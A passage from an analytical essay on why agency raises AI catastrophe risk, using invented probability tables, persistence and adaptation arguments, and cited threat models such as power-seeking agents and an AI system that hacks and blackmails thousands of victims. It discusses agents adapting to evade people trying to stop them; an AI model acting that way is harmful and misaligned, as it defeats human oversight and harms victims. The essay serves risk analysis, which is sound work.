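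The word "non-redundant" also matters. If a state weapons programme uses an AI agent to design a virus that its scientists could have designed with a non-agentic tool, the system's agency is redundant. If a novice could not have designed the virus without an agent to correct mistakes and carry on after failures, the system's agency is not redundant. Counting the disasters in which an agent took part would therefore overstate how many happened because of its agency.

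*Reductive INUS theory* criticises attempts to define causation in terms of INUS conditions, because the same pattern of co-occurrence can fit more than one causal structure. That criticism matters little here, where the term only describes the part agency plays in an argument. The term has two more serious limits. Electricity is also an INUS condition of an AI catastrophe, so the label alone doesn't make agency important. And no realistic list of conditions makes catastrophe certain, as Carlsmith's estimates illustrate. Judging how much agency matters therefore requires probabilities.

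### How a property can matter without being necessary or sufficient

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a system leading to catastrophe is as follows.

| | Not an agent | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 0% | 0% |
| Highly capable system | 2% | 10% |

Neither property carries the risk alone in this table. Weak systems carry no risk whether or not they are agents, so capability is necessary for risk and agency is not sufficient. Agency isn't necessary either, because capable non-agents carry a 2% risk. But making a capable system agentic multiplies that risk by five, to 10%, so the size of the risk depends on both properties.

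*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* similarly treats agency as a parameter, with possible futures ranging from catastrophe by default to advanced AI systems that behave more like tools. According to the table, the effect of changing agency depends on capability.

Simple comparisons between agents and non-agents are misleading when the two groups differ in capability. A researcher might examine 990 weak agents, 10 highly capable agents and 100 highly capable non-agents, and find an average risk of 0.1% among the agents and 2% among the non-agents. The researcher could conclude that agents are twenty times safer, even though being an agent doesn't reduce the risk at any level of capability. For the same reason, we can learn little about capable agents from years of experience with harmless thermostats, game programs and simple robots.

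No simple policy follows from the table either. If developers responded to a ban on capable agents by replacing each agent with one non-agent, the risk from each system would fall by four-fifths. But if they replaced each agent with six non-agents, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one led to catastrophe would be about 11%, slightly more than for the original agent. Keeping every system weak would eliminate the risk, but it would also mean forgoing everything that capable AI could do for people. The figures are also averages over different users and settings, so restricting a design tool to trusted laboratories could reduce its 2% risk considerably without changing the tool.

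Real systems won't fit neatly into four boxes. Planning is both a part of agency and a skill, so a system that gets better at planning becomes more agentic and more capable at the same time.

### What agency adds to capability

One reason an agent might carry more risk than a tool with the same knowledge and problem-solving ability is that it can keep trying. Suppose each attempt to break into a network has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent. A person who asks a tool for help and gives up after 20 attempts has about an 18% chance of getting in. An agent that makes 500 attempts has a chance of more than 99%. A determined person could also try 500 times, but the effort and patience required are much less of an obstacle for an agent. Persistence doesn't help a system that has no chance of success on any attempt, which is one reason weak agents remain harmless.

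An agent can also adapt when people try to stop it. Suppose a network has ten weak points and its defenders repair nine. A fixed program that only ever attacks one point, chosen at random, has a one in ten chance of getting in. An agent that can find and try the others will get in unless somebody notices it first. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contrasts power-seeking agents with a nuclear meltdown, which doesn't adapt to efforts to contain it.

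Adaptation does not strictly require an agent. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without planning, and a person with a good tool can think of another approach when one fails. But evolution takes many generations, and the person needs time to understand what went wrong. An agent can adapt within a single attempt, and it can sometimes anticipate a defence before anyone builds it.

The last difference is that a tool needs more human attention than an agent. A person who uses a tool has to ask the questions, read the answers and decide what to do, which limits how many projects one person can pursue. Aguirre gives the example of a criminal group whose AI system hacks, impersonates, spies on and blackmails thousands of victims at once. Suppose each victim needs one carefully written message a day, and a criminal with a good writing tool takes ten minutes over each. One criminal could handle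 48 victims in an eight-hour day, so 2,000 victims would require 42 criminals, while one criminal with an agent might be enough. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems can run many copies of themselves in parallel and exchange information quickly, so the number of victims is limited mostly by computing power.

Ordinary software already removes part of this limit. A program with almost no agency can send the same fraudulent email to millions of people. But it can't hold a different conversation with each person who replies, and connecting it to a language model to do so would make the whole system an agent.

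Forty-two criminals would have to trust one another, and any of them could make a mistake, lose their nerve or talk to the police. An agent that makes most of them unnecessary saves human attention, but it also removes a safeguard, because there are fewer chances to catch the harm.
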